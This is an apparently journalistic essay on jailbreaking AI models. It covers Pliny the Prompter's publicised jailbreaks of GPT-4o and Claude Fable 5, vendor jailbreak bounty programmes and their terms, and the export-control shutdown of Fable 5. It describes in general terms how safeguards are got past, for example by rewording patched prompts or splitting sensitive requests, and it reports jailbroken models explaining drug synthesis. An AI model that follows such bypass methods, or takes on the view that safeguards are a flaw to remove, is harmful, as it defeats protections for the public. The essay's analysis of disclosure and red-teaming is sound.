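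A gap that large gives professionals a strong reason to apply, and it lets OpenAI offer dangerous capabilities to some people but not everyone. Vetting also covers people who use a model to study other products, which a safe harbour for AI research cannot do. Trusted Access seems the closer match for reverse-engineering a television, since finding out where a set sends its data doesn't require a model that can build attacks. It is not known whether log4j had applied to either scheme.

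But vetting has the same weaknesses that Longpre and colleagues found in researcher access programmes. OpenAI chooses who gets in and warns that applying to Daybreak does not guarantee a place. A security company can show a list of clients, whereas someone curious about their own television may have nothing to show. Approval to use a security model is also different from permission to test its safeguards, so a participant who wanted to jailbreak it would still need to check the vendor's testing policy.

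Some people who fail to get access, or don't want to ask for it, will move to models they can run themselves. Matt Brown, a security consultant who had met similar restrictions, used the downloadable model GLM 5.3 to find hidden Bluetooth commands in a gas monitor on his propane tank. After the ban, log4j bought three more machines to complete a cluster at home. Vendors can't suspend him there or see what he is doing, and they can't stop an attacker who does the same. He estimated that a home cluster makes sense only for people who can spare $50,000 to $100,000, and he hoped that nobody would borrow money to follow him.

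## Pliny the Prompter, who publishes jailbreaks

The best-known public jailbreaker calls himself Pliny the Prompter or Pliny the Liberator, after the Roman naturalist Pliny the Elder. He bypasses the safeguards of new commercial models, often within hours of their release, and posts the results on X. Vendors have blocked his prompts, warned him, banned him and disputed his claims, and one has reportedly hired him.

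Pliny told VentureBeat (2024) that he had started jailbreaking about nine months earlier and had never jailbroken anything before. The outlet says his Discord community, where members share jailbreaks, began in May 2023. That is before he says he started, so one of the dates is probably wrong.

### GPT-4o and "Godmode"

OpenAI launched its model GPT-4o at about 10:30 a.m. Pacific time on 13 May 2024. At 2:29 p.m. Pliny posted a prompt that got past the model's restrictions. Anyone could paste it into ChatGPT and get explicit song lyrics or an attempt at a diagnosis from an X-ray, both of which the model would otherwise have refused. OpenAI later blocked the prompt.

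On 29 May he released "Godmode GPT", a customised version of ChatGPT made with OpenAI's own tool. The jailbreak was built in, so users did not have to paste anything. According to Tom's Hardware's *'Godmode' GPT-4o jailbreak released by hacker* (2024), his screenshots showed it explaining how to make methamphetamine. OpenAI removed the chatbot within hours, after it had spread on X and the news site Futurism had reported on it.

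OpenAI took down the tool but apparently left its maker alone. Pliny told VentureBeat that no vendor had ever banned him, though he had received his "fair share of warnings". He also said that vendors or their allies had contacted him and were impressed, and that most of them saw public jailbreaking as a service to them, but his word is the only evidence for any of these claims.

Pliny had little formal permission for this work. OpenAI's terms prohibited jailbreaking, and its safe harbour protected only researchers who followed its policy. Someone who posts a working prompt on launch day, before the company has had time to respond, would struggle to claim that protection.

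It is also unclear how much OpenAI's fixes achieved. Pliny said that, to his knowledge, no vendor had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks. He said that when people told him a prompt had stopped working, he could revive it by retrying a few times or changing a couple of words. Nobody has checked this claim systematically, but it is compatible with VentureBeat's report that OpenAI patched the GPT-4o prompt, because a vendor can block one wording without fixing the underlying weakness.

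### The ban and the contract work

Pliny says OpenAI banned him in April 2025, then reversed the ban and apologised. If so, he fared much better than Reid Southen, whom Midjourney suspended several times without explanation. Pliny's large following may have helped, since a ban on a famous jailbreaker quickly becomes public. An unknown customer who sent the same prompts would have had only the ordinary appeals process.

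He has also reportedly done contract work for OpenAI. In 2024 he told VentureBeat that he did contract work, "including some red teaming", but did not name a client. Any such contract with OpenAI would have authorised only the tests it covered. TIME put him on its 2025 list of the 100 most influential people in AI.

His relations with Anthropic were worse. In February 2025 the company invited the public to break a new set of safeguards in a challenge with several levels. Pliny reached the end, but Anthropic said a fault in the interface had let people advance without beating the safeguards. He was unwilling to start again for the company's benefit and wanted it to release the data participants had produced.

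Both positions were reasonable. Anthropic could not count a level as broken if the model had never given a forbidden answer. But Anthropic was also asking Pliny to hand over methods that it would keep private, when he normally shares them with everyone.

### Why people jailbreak models

Pliny told VentureBeat that he jailbreaks models partly because he hates being told he can't do something, and that each new jailbreak feels like a personal victory over the vendors' researchers and resources. He wants people to see what current AI can do and to realise that filters are largely futile. He also wants vendors to remove the restrictions altogether, partly because he thinks this would make a future conflict between humans and sentient AI less likely.

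This last aim sets him apart from most security researchers, who report a flaw so that the vendor can fix it. Pliny partly regards the safeguards themselves as the flaw. Yet in the same interview he defended jailbreaking as the best chance of finding harmful vulnerabilities and patching them before they get out of hand.

Mixed motives are common among jailbreakers. Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people for *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023) in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. They first approached the people who posted most about attacks on language models, then asked each to suggest others. The group included professors, software engineers, an artist, a penetration tester (someone paid to break into computer systems) and a person who did inventory at a cannabis farm.

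Most of them worked on jailbreaks in their own time, out of curiosity or for fun. One said he could get "trapped for an hour or two" trying variations of a prompt he had not meant to explore. Another asked, "Does it need a purpose? It's just fun!" Several set themselves standard challenges, such as getting a model to give a recipe for methamphetamine. This may be why drug recipes turn up so often in public jailbreaks, including Pliny's. The recipe shows that the jailbreak worked, and the person asking usually has no use for it.

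Many also worried about what would happen if nobody tested the models in public. One participant did not want Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, or anyone else to believe he had his models under control, because they would "break down immediately" against a clever opponent. Others wanted an audience or a job. Some already worked as researchers or on a company's red team, and even these professionals collected techniques from Twitter.

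None of the participants said they wanted to do harm. Inie and colleagues acknowledge that people were unlikely to confess to crimes in an interview, and they made the absence of malice part of their definition of red teaming, so their study can't show how many jailbreakers are malicious. It describes people who spent hours trying to get forbidden answers for harmless reasons.

### The case for publishing

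A jailbreak that anyone can repeat corrects a false belief about how safe a model is. If a vendor says its model will refuse certain requests, companies will build products on that promise and officials may rely on it. The GPT-4o prompt showed within four hours that they should not rely on it. The prompt was also unusually good evidence, because people could try it themselves without having to trust Pliny or OpenAI. If he had reported it privately, OpenAI could have blocked that wording and left everyone else believing the safeguards worked.

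Developers need to know which weaknesses have no reliable fix. One of Inie and colleagues' interviewees argued that some applications should not exist until someone solves prompt injection, and that their developers won't realise this unless they hear about the attack. His example was a website that wrote and illustrated children's stories. After someone explained the attack to its makers, they tried it on their own site and got pictures of people with their heads cut off. He had not attacked the site himself, so a private explanation was enough in this case. But he could only warn developers he knew about, and a public post can reach others.

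Secrecy also helps attackers. They look for jailbreaks anyway and have no reason to report them, so secrecy mainly leaves users uninformed. Several people independently came across the trick that made ChatGPT repeat its training data while the Google DeepMind team was still preparing its report. A jailbreaker who finds something in an afternoon can assume others will too.

Pliny had little to gain from private reporting in any case, since few vendors accepted reports of jailbreaks. Even where a channel exists, a report may lead to nothing, as Matthew Green's did, whereas publicity gives vendors a reason to act.

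### The case against

Far more people can copy a jailbreak than can invent one. Inie and colleagues describe a study of 92 users in which people without special training jailbroke models, though those who rated their own knowledge more highly tended to succeed more often. A published prompt removes that difference. In another study they cite, researchers collected 78 prompts from a single website and found that the prompts could consistently get round ChatGPT's restrictions in 40 kinds of use. "Godmode" made jailbreaking easier still, because a user only had to open it and ask.

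Copying a published jailbreak does more harm as safeguards improve, because it saves attackers more work. If anyone can break a model in a few minutes, a published prompt saves only those minutes. But experts at the AI Security Institute needed far longer to break a better-defended model, and publishing a method like theirs would let others skip that work. The argument that attackers would find the same jailbreak anyway is therefore weaker for the models whose safeguards matter most.

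Pliny's claim that vendors never fully patch his jailbreaks also weakens the case for publishing them. Full disclosure of a software bug leaves users exposed for a while, but it can force the company to fix the bug permanently. If small changes are enough to get a jailbreak past every patch, publishing it gives attackers a lasting tool and the public only a warning. He could have given the same warning by posting the model's answers without the prompt.

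The people harmed by a jailbreak may have nothing to do with the dispute between jailbreaker and vendor. Members of Pliny's Discord community shared AI images of Taylor Swift drinking alcohol. Those images are mild, but the same method of getting past a filter for public figures could produce sexual ones. When VentureBeat raised the controversy over fake images of Swift, Pliny asked whether the person who wrote the prompt, the company that made the model or the model itself was responsible. That is a fair question about liability, but it does not explain why the person in the picture should be harmed so that a weakness can be made public.

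One interviewee in the 2022–23 study had heard a similar complaint. Someone told him they wished he had not written about jailbreaks, because he was turning them into a new craze. No other participant reported such criticism, and he had received it only once.

Which of these arguments is stronger depends on what the model can do. A reader of Tom's Hardware pointed out that a search engine would find nearly everything "Godmode" offered. That is a strong defence of publishing a jailbreak for GPT-4o, but it fails for a model that can find unknown flaws in software and write code to exploit them, because that model's answers are not already on the web. A tester who gets past such a model's safeguards can still announce it, describe the kind of answer obtained and give the working method only to the vendor or an independent laboratory. But the public then has to take someone's word that the method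 works, as it did when Pliny turned to Anthropic's newest model.

### The dispute over Claude Fable 5

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It has the same underlying abilities as Mythos 5, which the company offers only to approved users, but with extra safeguards. Separate classifiers check for requests about cyberattacks, dangerous biology or dangerous chemistry. When they find one, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead.

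Shortly after the launch, Pliny announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. He said he had used several AI agents together to get useful information from the model on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he published screenshots and what he presented as the model's system prompt. Anthropic had not confirmed that the prompt was genuine, according to VPN Central's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* (2026).

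Anthropic answered that this was not a jailbreak of its safety systems. It said a real jailbreak would have to defeat the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a biological weapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. According to the company, Pliny had only coaxed the model into continuing after it refused in conversation, which is possible with nearly every language model. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained general information from public sources. It had also reviewed recent use of the model and found no sign that anyone had bypassed the safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

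The dispute was partly about the meaning of "jailbreak". On the usual definition, a prompt that overcomes a model's refusals is a jailbreak, because refusals are a safeguard. Anthropic reserved the term for a failure of the classifiers, which work independently of the model and can block an answer it would have given. Evidence that Pliny had overcome Fable 5's refusals would therefore not show that he had beaten its classifiers. He had told VentureBeat in 2024 that products with strict filtering steps were among the hardest to break.

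Anthropic's other points are harder to check. Outsiders can judge from the screenshots whether the information was already public, but only Anthropic has records of which model wrote each answer. Its claim that some outputs did not come from Fable 5 is plausible, because the system is designed to pass sensitive requests to Opus 4.8. The review of recent use is weaker evidence, because it could miss harmful work that was split into innocent-looking pieces. VPN Central lists splitting sensitive requests this way among the methods Pliny allegedly used.

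Commentators disagreed about what had happened. The security expert Bruce Schneier accepted the claim, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction meant to stop the model from creating cyberattacks "was bypassed within days". He did not mention Anthropic's distinction between refusals and classifiers in that short post.

0DIN's *One Jailbreak Made Headlines We Already Had 11* (2026) is further evidence that Fable 5 was imperfect. 0DIN, a company that pays bounties for AI flaws, tested its catalogue of known attacks against three of Anthropic's models. It counted 130 working jailbreaks for Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5, and expected to find more once it could resume testing. These figures suggest that the new safeguards helped a great deal. They contradict Anthropic's answer to Pliny only if some of the 11 got past the classifiers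 and produced seriously dangerous help. 0DIN also sells a tool for this kind of testing, so it has an interest in reporting that flaws remain.

0DIN blamed Pliny's post for the US government order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 offline on 12 June, but Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* attributes the order to a report by Amazon researchers. No independent tester is known to have reproduced Pliny's results and shown that they defeated the classifiers. The public evidence supports, at most, the claim that he got Fable 5 to say things it had at first refused to say.

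### The jailbreak he withheld

On 24 July 2026 Pliny announced that he had a universal jailbreak and would not publish it until after a disclosure period. He had posted the GPT-4o prompt within four hours of the model's launch, so this was a large move from full disclosure towards coordinated disclosure.

Delaying publication makes most sense for a universal jailbreak, because anyone who copies it can use it for many purposes. But the delay protects people only if the vendor has the details and uses the time to improve its defences.

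What Pliny meant by "universal" is also uncertain. In 2024 he had already praised one of his Claude jailbreaks for how universal it was. Vendors tend to use the word more strictly, and the definition can matter a great deal. In June, Willison (2026) noted that Anthropic still claimed nobody had found a universal jailbreak of Claude Mythos, and described the jailbreak behind the government's order as potential, narrow and "non-universal".

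Universal jailbreaks of leading models do exist. OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models on 9 July, about two weeks before Pliny's announcement, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) calls their safeguards "our most robust yet". According to *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, a blog post by the security company Penligent, the system card also reports that the AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing before the launch. The institute's experts developed some of them within hours. The jailbreaks kept working through long tasks, such as finding vulnerabilities and writing code to exploit them, and did not seem to make the model less capable. OpenAI says it reproduced the specific attacks and took measures against them.

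The institute's findings make it plausible that a skilled outsider could also find a universal jailbreak, but they are not evidence that Pliny did. The institute tested with OpenAI's cooperation, and OpenAI could reproduce the results. Pliny does not appear to have released his technique since July, and no vendor or independent tester is known to have confirmed that it works.

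## Bounties and reporting programmes for jailbreaks

OpenAI opened its first bug bounty in April 2023, inviting security researchers, ethical hackers and technology enthusiasts to look for flaws in its systems (OpenAI, 2023). The company would not pay for jailbreaks, although people were already posting them for ChatGPT online and TechTarget noted that several security researchers had recently found some. Anyone who got the model to give forbidden instructions had to report it on a separate form. Three years later, OpenAI was offering $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that worked on dangerous questions about biology.

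### Why the first bounties excluded jailbreaks

Bounties suit flaws that staff can check quickly and programmers can then fix. In the first days of OpenAI's bounty, about three-quarters of submissions got a decision within three hours, according to SC Media. Infosecurity Magazine reported that the company had paid for 409 security flaws by March 2026. OpenAI excluded jailbreaks because it did not consider them discrete bugs of this kind and because dealing with them often takes substantial research.

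Google explained in more detail in 2024 why its own bounty programme excluded jailbreaks. It argued that most jailbreaks affect only the user's own session. It also had trouble deciding whom to pay, because the bounty rewards the first person to report a flaw. Two prompts with different wording may exploit the same weakness, and it is hard to write a rule for deciding when they do. A model may also have an infinite number of jailbreaks, so Google could keep paying for them without making the model safe.

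Reports about AI were also hard to check, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. If an attack failed when Google's staff tried it, they could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or the attack worked only once in a hundred attempts. The scope rules that Google (2023) published at the start also excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

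Google acknowledged that jailbreaks had real, negative effects and reported that researchers kept asking it to include them in its bounty programme. It planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks.

### Anthropic's first bounty and the public challenge

In August 2024 Anthropic avoided most of these problems by paying for only one kind of jailbreak. It already ran an invitation-only bounty through HackerOne for safety problems in its public models. Its announcement, *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak that worked on high-risk subjects such as weapons and computer attacks. Participants tested safeguards that the company had not yet released. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get the model to answer a set number of specific harmful questions.

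A fixed list of questions makes a jailbreak much easier to judge. Staff can mark the answers, and they don't have to pay separately for every rewording that unlocks a single reply. A technique that works on a whole list of weapons questions is also serious, even if it affects only the tester's own session. Google's point about an infinite supply of jailbreaks still holds, but Anthropic was testing classifiers separate from the model, which it could retrain as reports came in without retraining the model itself.

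Anthropic reported the results in early 2025. Over about two months, 183 people spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more attacking the system, and none of them got it to answer all ten questions with a single jailbreak. The prototype was not ready for customers because it refused too many harmless requests and cost too much to run.

Anthropic then put a more usable version online and invited the public to attack it from 3 to 10 February 2025. The challenge had eight levels, with questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants sent more than 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours on it. The system withstood the attacks for about five days. By the end, four people had passed all eight levels, one of them with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid the winners $55,000 in total.

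### What it means when nobody finds a universal jailbreak

The two results are only weak evidence that the prototype was more secure than the public version, because both systems could have been equally hard to break. If testers found a universal jailbreak once every 3,700 hours on average, as they did in February, a system would still get through 3,000 hours of testing unbroken about 44% of the time. This estimate is rough, because it relies on a single success and treats every hour of testing as equally likely to produce one.

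The same calculation can be applied to Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic said it had carried out more than 1,000 hours of internal and external red teaming before the launch. If the system were as breakable as the one from February 2025, testers would still find no universal jailbreak in that time about three times out of four. A clean result after 1,000 hours is good evidence that a universal jailbreak takes more than a few afternoons to find, but weak evidence that a determined group with several months would fail.

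Hours are also a poor measure of effort because testers vary widely in skill. The AI Security Institute's experts needed only hours to find some of their universal jailbreaks for GPT-5.6. A team that has already broken several similar systems may find more in a week than people new to a system would find in a thousand hours.

A result also depends on what the programme counts as a success. Under an all-or-nothing rule, someone who gets detailed answers to nine of ten questions has not found a universal jailbreak, even though an attacker might need only one of those answers. The 11 attacks that worked on Fable 5 in 0DIN's tests are therefore consistent with a claim that nobody had found a universal jailbreak.

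Finally, a bounty reveals only the jailbreaks that people choose to report. A criminal group has no reason to report one, and a researcher who wants to publish may prefer not to take part. If no jailbreaks are reported, the vendor can learn that its safeguards resisted the participants, under the programme's rules and in the time they spent. It would need other evidence, such as monitoring of real use, to learn whether anyone else had already succeeded.

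### From short contests to standing programmes

Vendors now run these bounties continuously, and the rewards have gone up. In May 2025 Anthropic (2025) offered $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of an updated version of its Constitutional Classifiers, which follow a written list of principles about what the model may discuss. Testers tried to break the classifiers on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 22 May, four days after that contest closed, Anthropic moved the testers to a new programme for Claude Opus 4. It also began accepting reports from people who had found universal jailbreaks for biological threats on social media or other public sites.

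OpenAI began a similar programme in July 2025 with its *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025), which asked for one prompt that would get ChatGPT agent to answer ten questions about biology and chemistry. For its next contest, on GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person to do this with a single prompt and $10,000 to the first team to do it with several. Applications were open for three weeks. In April 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) kept the top prize but cut the number of questions to five.

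In July 2026 OpenAI made the biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It may have raised the reward because universal jailbreaks had become harder to find, because it had become more worried about them, or because it wanted to attract better testers. In the announcement, OpenAI gave no reason for the increase and did not mention whether anyone had won an earlier round, information that would have helped outsiders choose between these explanations.

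### One submission from application to payment

Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) sets out the terms of the company's standing bounty as of 16 March. A researcher who believes she can get past Anthropic's classifiers first fills in an application form, which Anthropic reviews on a rolling basis. If Anthropic accepts her, it invites her through HackerOne, where she needs an account. She signs a non-disclosure agreement and opens a developer account with Anthropic, using an email address that HackerOne gives her.

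She then receives a list of harmful questions about biology and a free "model alias", neither of which ordinary customers get. The alias is a name that gives her access to the same model and classifiers that protect Anthropic's most advanced public model. She is permitted to use it only for red-teaming. Because her traffic carries a known name, Anthropic can tell her prompts apart from those of an attacker asking the same questions.

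Under Anthropic's rule, a technique has to work on a wide range of the questions and draw out highly specific information. A textbook answer about how a disease spreads would presumably earn nothing. OpenAI's definition of success is more mechanical. Its April 2026 rules required one prompt to produce answers to all five questions, starting from an empty chat and without setting off the moderation system. Anthropic's rule leaves more to judgement but can reward a technique that works on most of the list.

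A researcher can submit a report at any time. Anthropic's staff use an internal rubric to grade the answers her jailbreak drew from the model for detail and accuracy, and pay on a sliding scale up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak. The company alone decides whether she has revealed enough harmful information to be paid. Its terms set no deadline for a decision and do not describe an appeal. If she has found an ordinary software flaw, such as a way to run commands on Anthropic's database, she has to report it through the separate security programme.

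After payment, a participant in Anthropic's programme may tell people that it exists and that she took part. She may not describe her jailbreak without Anthropic's agreement, even after the company has fixed it. The question set, the classifiers, the models she tested and the names of other participants are also confidential. Anthropic may indefinitely use, store or publish everything she submits.

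Researchers who want more certainty about timing can go to 0DIN, Mozilla's AI bug bounty, which pays for flaws in other companies' models. Under terms updated on 2 October 2026, a researcher can first send a short summary that names the model and describes the flaw in general terms. Within three business days, 0DIN says whether the flaw is in scope and roughly what it would pay. The researcher can then decide whether to hand over the details, so they don't have to reveal a method before learning whether it is worth anything.

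0DIN tries to validate the full report within two weeks and pays within 30 days of signing a contract with the researcher, who must show a government identity document. It also has rules for duplicate reports, a problem that troubled Google. If several people report the same flaw of medium or higher severity within seven days, they share the reward. For minor flaws, the second person gets half the bounty and the third gets a fifth.

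### An open programme for hacking jailbreaks

The biology bounties are limited to selected testers and a narrow subject. In July 2026 Anthropic launched a HackerOne programme for security researchers to report jailbreaks that get Fable 5 to help with computer attacks. The announcement lists no reward or publication rules. Anthropic said it would review the reports, and it published a draft scale for rating how severe such jailbreaks are.

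Deciding what counts as a jailbreak is harder in computer security than in biology, because defenders and attackers often need the same help. Anthropic therefore sorted requests into four groups. It intends to block everything in the most dangerous group, including writing ransomware and sabotaging power or water systems. It also blocks exploit development and penetration testing for now, although professionals do both every day, because it cannot yet reliably tell who is authorised. It allows many lower-risk requests, such as scanning publicly accessible systems, but blocks a large share of them as a safety margin. It intends to allow ordinary defensive work, such as fixing a known flaw.

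A prompt that gets Fable 5 to write ransomware is clearly worth reporting under this scheme. Getting it to fix a bug it had wrongly refused to touch is a minor finding, because Anthropic never intended to block that work. Revealing the system prompt is also minor, because the company publishes it. Anthropic lists bug bounties as a high-risk activity, so Fable 5 may refuse to help someone look for flaws in another company's product even when that company is paying for the search.

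### How the other programmes compare

In March 2026, OpenAI announced a public safety bounty to run alongside its security and biology programmes. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks but covers several things that OpenAI had previously treated only as misconduct. For example, OpenAI will pay for outputs that reveal proprietary information about a model's reasoning, although in 2024 it threatened to cut off users who tried to see o1's reasoning. It also accepts reports of ways to get round account bans. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, which summarises a news report. Prompt injection attacks must work at least half the time to qualify, which avoids the problem Google had with attacks that succeed once in a hundred attempts.

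Google announced a separate reward programme for AI flaws in *How we’re securing the AI frontier* (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025). Jailbreaks, prompt injections and alignment problems stayed out of scope, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*. By then Google had paid more than $430,000 for flaws in its AI products, up from just over $50,000 a year earlier. TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* puts the maximum reward at $30,000, above the $20,000 in SecurityWeek's headline.

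Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program*, which covers the company's consumer assistant, pays for prompt injection only if the attack affects the security of someone other than the attacker. 0DIN's *Program Scope* is the only one of these documents that offers money for everyday jailbreaks, generally between $500 and $1,000. But it does not pay for getting Claude to explain how to make illegal drugs, which is the standard challenge for many hobbyists.

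| Programme and date | In scope | Who may take part | Maximum reward | May testers publish? | Protection promised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, security (undated copy of the rules) | Security flaws; no jailbreaks | Public | $20,000, which may be out of date | With OpenAI's authorisation, which it aims to give within 90 days | Legal safe harbour, also for research on models |
| OpenAI, safety (25 March 2026) | Hijacked agents, leaked proprietary information, evasion of account controls | Public, by application | $7,500, according to Briefly (March 2026) | Not stated in the announcement | Not stated in the announcement |
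| OpenAI, biology (9 July 2026) | Universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 | Selected applicants with a ChatGPT account | $50,000 | No, non-disclosure agreement | Not stated in the announcement |
| Google, AI flaws (6 October 2025) | Security flaws and abuse; no jailbreaks | Public | $30,000, according to TechRadar (October 2025) | Yes, after reasonable notice, under Google's 2024 policy | General commitment to work with good-faith researchers (2024) |
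| Microsoft, Copilot (20 October 2026) | Security flaws; no harmful content | Public, with a personal account | $30,000, or more at Microsoft's discretion | Yes, under coordinated disclosure | Legal safe harbour |
| 0DIN (2 October 2026) | Jailbreaks and other flaws in widely used models and applications | Adults outside sanctioned countries with no business ties to Mozilla or the vendor | $15,000 | 0DIN publishes, once its conditions are met | None |

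The last column contains no promise to keep a tester's account open. This lack of protection is most serious at 0DIN, because Mozilla cannot waive Anthropic's or OpenAI's terms. Someone who finds a Claude jailbreak through an ordinary account and sells it to 0DIN may earn $500 but lose the account.

The maximum rewards are also a poor guide to what a typical tester will earn. Microsoft pays $30,000 only for a critical flaw with a complete report, and $3,000 if the report is incomplete. OpenAI's biology bounty has the highest maximum in the table, but someone could work on it for weeks and get nothing.

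### Credit and jobs

Many testers want recognition as much as money. In its security rules, OpenAI promises public credit to the first person to report a flaw that leads to a change in its code or settings. OpenAI's file of reporting instructions for researchers also links to a hall of fame and to its security job openings. Microsoft may acknowledge people whose reports lead to a fix even if they don't qualify for a payment. 0DIN names researchers in its published advisories, unless they prefer to stay anonymous, and has an optional leaderboard.

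Jailbreakers find it harder to get this kind of credit. OpenAI's promise applies only if a report leads to a change in code or settings. A report about a model's behaviour may never do so, and the company directs such reports to a separate form. A participant in Anthropic's biology bounty can list the programme on a CV but can't explain what she found, so her selection is the only public evidence of her skill, whether or not she broke the classifiers.

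Vendors sometimes thank testers in a system card, the document they publish about a model's abilities and risks. OpenAI listed its outside experts by name in the GPT-4 system card in March 2023, and added that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. This disclaimer is useful to testers because a company benefits from saying that respected specialists examined its product, and readers might otherwise assume that the specialists approved of it.

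Credit can also lead to work, as some jailbreakers Inie and colleagues interviewed had hoped. Pliny reportedly moved from breaking OpenAI's models without permission to testing them under contract. A job gives a tester better access and a regular income, but it changes what they can do with their findings. Under 0DIN's rules, a contractor for a vendor cannot claim a bounty for a flaw in that vendor's products. The rule prevents people from selling what they learned at work, but it may also keep a model's most experienced testers from reporting its flaws through an independent programme.

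### The dispute over confidentiality

The most serious objection to private bounties is that they let a vendor buy silence. A tester who finds that a safeguard fails badly cannot warn the companies that rely on it, and the vendor can decide whether anyone else learns of the result. Pliny had a related complaint about the February 2025 challenge and wanted Anthropic to release the data from it.

Vendors have a good reason for some of this secrecy. A working universal jailbreak for biological weapons is dangerous to publish, and a vendor may not be able to block it completely. The test questions also need protecting, because they reveal what information the vendor thinks an attacker lacks and a leaked list would let applicants prepare answers in advance. For ordinary security flaws, Anthropic promises in its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to work with researchers towards "timely and safe disclosure".

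But the restrictions go further than these reasons require. Anthropic forbids participants from revealing even resolved jailbreaks without its consent. Reporting that a tester got answers to eight of ten questions, without revealing the method, would tell customers a great deal while giving attackers very little. The wording also does not clearly exempt jailbreaks that participants found on their own before joining, so anyone with an unpublished one should ask about it before signing.

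Vendors could answer much of the criticism by committing in advance to publish the number of testers, the hours they spent and the number of successes. Anthropic published those figures in 2025, including the embarrassing ones from February, apparently without harming anyone. OpenAI's July 2026 announcement did not include them for the earlier rounds. As long as publication is voluntary, vendors will probably say more about the bounties that went well.

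Google's disclosure policy is much more generous, and the company will comment on a researcher's draft, but it has never had to apply that policy to a paid programme for universal jailbreaks. 0DIN's policy falls in between. If a vendor does not respond to three contact attempts over two weeks, 0DIN will publish a flaw in an application within 30 days. A vendor that responds gets up to 120 days to fix it. 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model only once it judges that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models. If Google is right that jailbreaks may be impossible to eliminate, 0DIN might never publish some of them.

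A researcher who disagrees with a vendor about publication also has to be careful how they argue. OpenAI withdraws its safe harbour from anyone who uses threats to get a response, and its disclosure page requires people to share incident reports without conditions. Telling the company when one plans to publish is normal, but offering to stay quiet for money would look like extortion.

### Who gets invited, and what happens to everything else

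Longpre and colleagues warned that companies may choose testers who share their values, and private bounties carry the same risk. OpenAI invites a "vetted list of trusted bio red-teamers" and reviews applications from others. Nobody outside the company can see whom it turned down, so a qualified critic who is rejected can't show that criticism was the reason.

In 2024 and again in 2025, Anthropic said it kept the group small so that it could respond to each submission promptly and with useful comments, and that it planned to admit more people later. It has partly done so, since the standing bounty takes applications all year and security researchers can submit hacking jailbreaks without applying to the biology programme. Safety is another reason to select participants, because it would be reckless to give every applicant a list of dangerous biology questions and a free account on which to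 try them.

Selecting applicants is therefore reasonable for biology bounties, but it would be more credible if someone other than the vendor did it. The independent reviewers whom Longpre and colleagues proposed for researcher access could also select bounty participants. They could check an applicant's skills and background without asking what the applicant had written about the company.

The large vendors do accept findings that fall outside every programme's scope, despite complaints that researchers have nowhere to send them. OpenAI has its form for model behaviour and says it may, in very limited cases, reward academic research on model safety. Its safety bounty may also pay for an unlisted flaw if it leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix. Anthropic accepts safety reports by email, Google takes them through the feedback buttons in its products, and Microsoft's reporting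 site has a category called "AI derived harm".

These channels offer much less than a bounty does. A person who uses one usually has no promise of a reply, a deadline, credit or payment, and may never learn whether the vendor did anything. The vendor may also send them to another company. Microsoft, for example, asks people who find a vulnerability in an OpenAI model to report it to OpenAI, even if they found it through Copilot. If the finding is a jailbreak, OpenAI will send them to its unpaid form. 0DIN lists Copilot among the products it covers and might buy the same jailbreak, but selling it there would not give the person either company's permission for the testing that produced it.

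## The jailbreak report that took Claude Fable 5 offline

On 12 June 2026, three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, the US government put export controls on the model because researchers at Amazon had found a way past its safeguards. Anthropic shut it off for every user that night and restored it on 1 July. According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), the government had never before explicitly limited the release of a leading AI model. The researchers had published nothing, but Amazon had told Anthropic about the flaw, and then Amazon's chief executive told the government.

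### From launch to shutdown

Fable 5 is the safeguarded version of Mythos 5. Anthropic told the government several times that it planned to release the model on 9 June, and officials did not object, according to a source close to the company in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

On Thursday 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned his researchers' findings to White House officials during a call about something else. The officials encouraged him to raise the findings with the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, and he spoke to Bessent the same day. Axios reports that Amazon called officials that night to share a report on the jailbreak, and that at least five other companies called senior officials on Thursday evening and Friday morning.

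The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the government called at 1 p.m. Eastern time and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, citing an unexplained "national security threat". The formal order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), nearly three hours after that deadline.

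The order required Anthropic to get government approval before offering either model to anyone abroad or to any foreign national in the United States, including its own employees. US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had cut off everyone.

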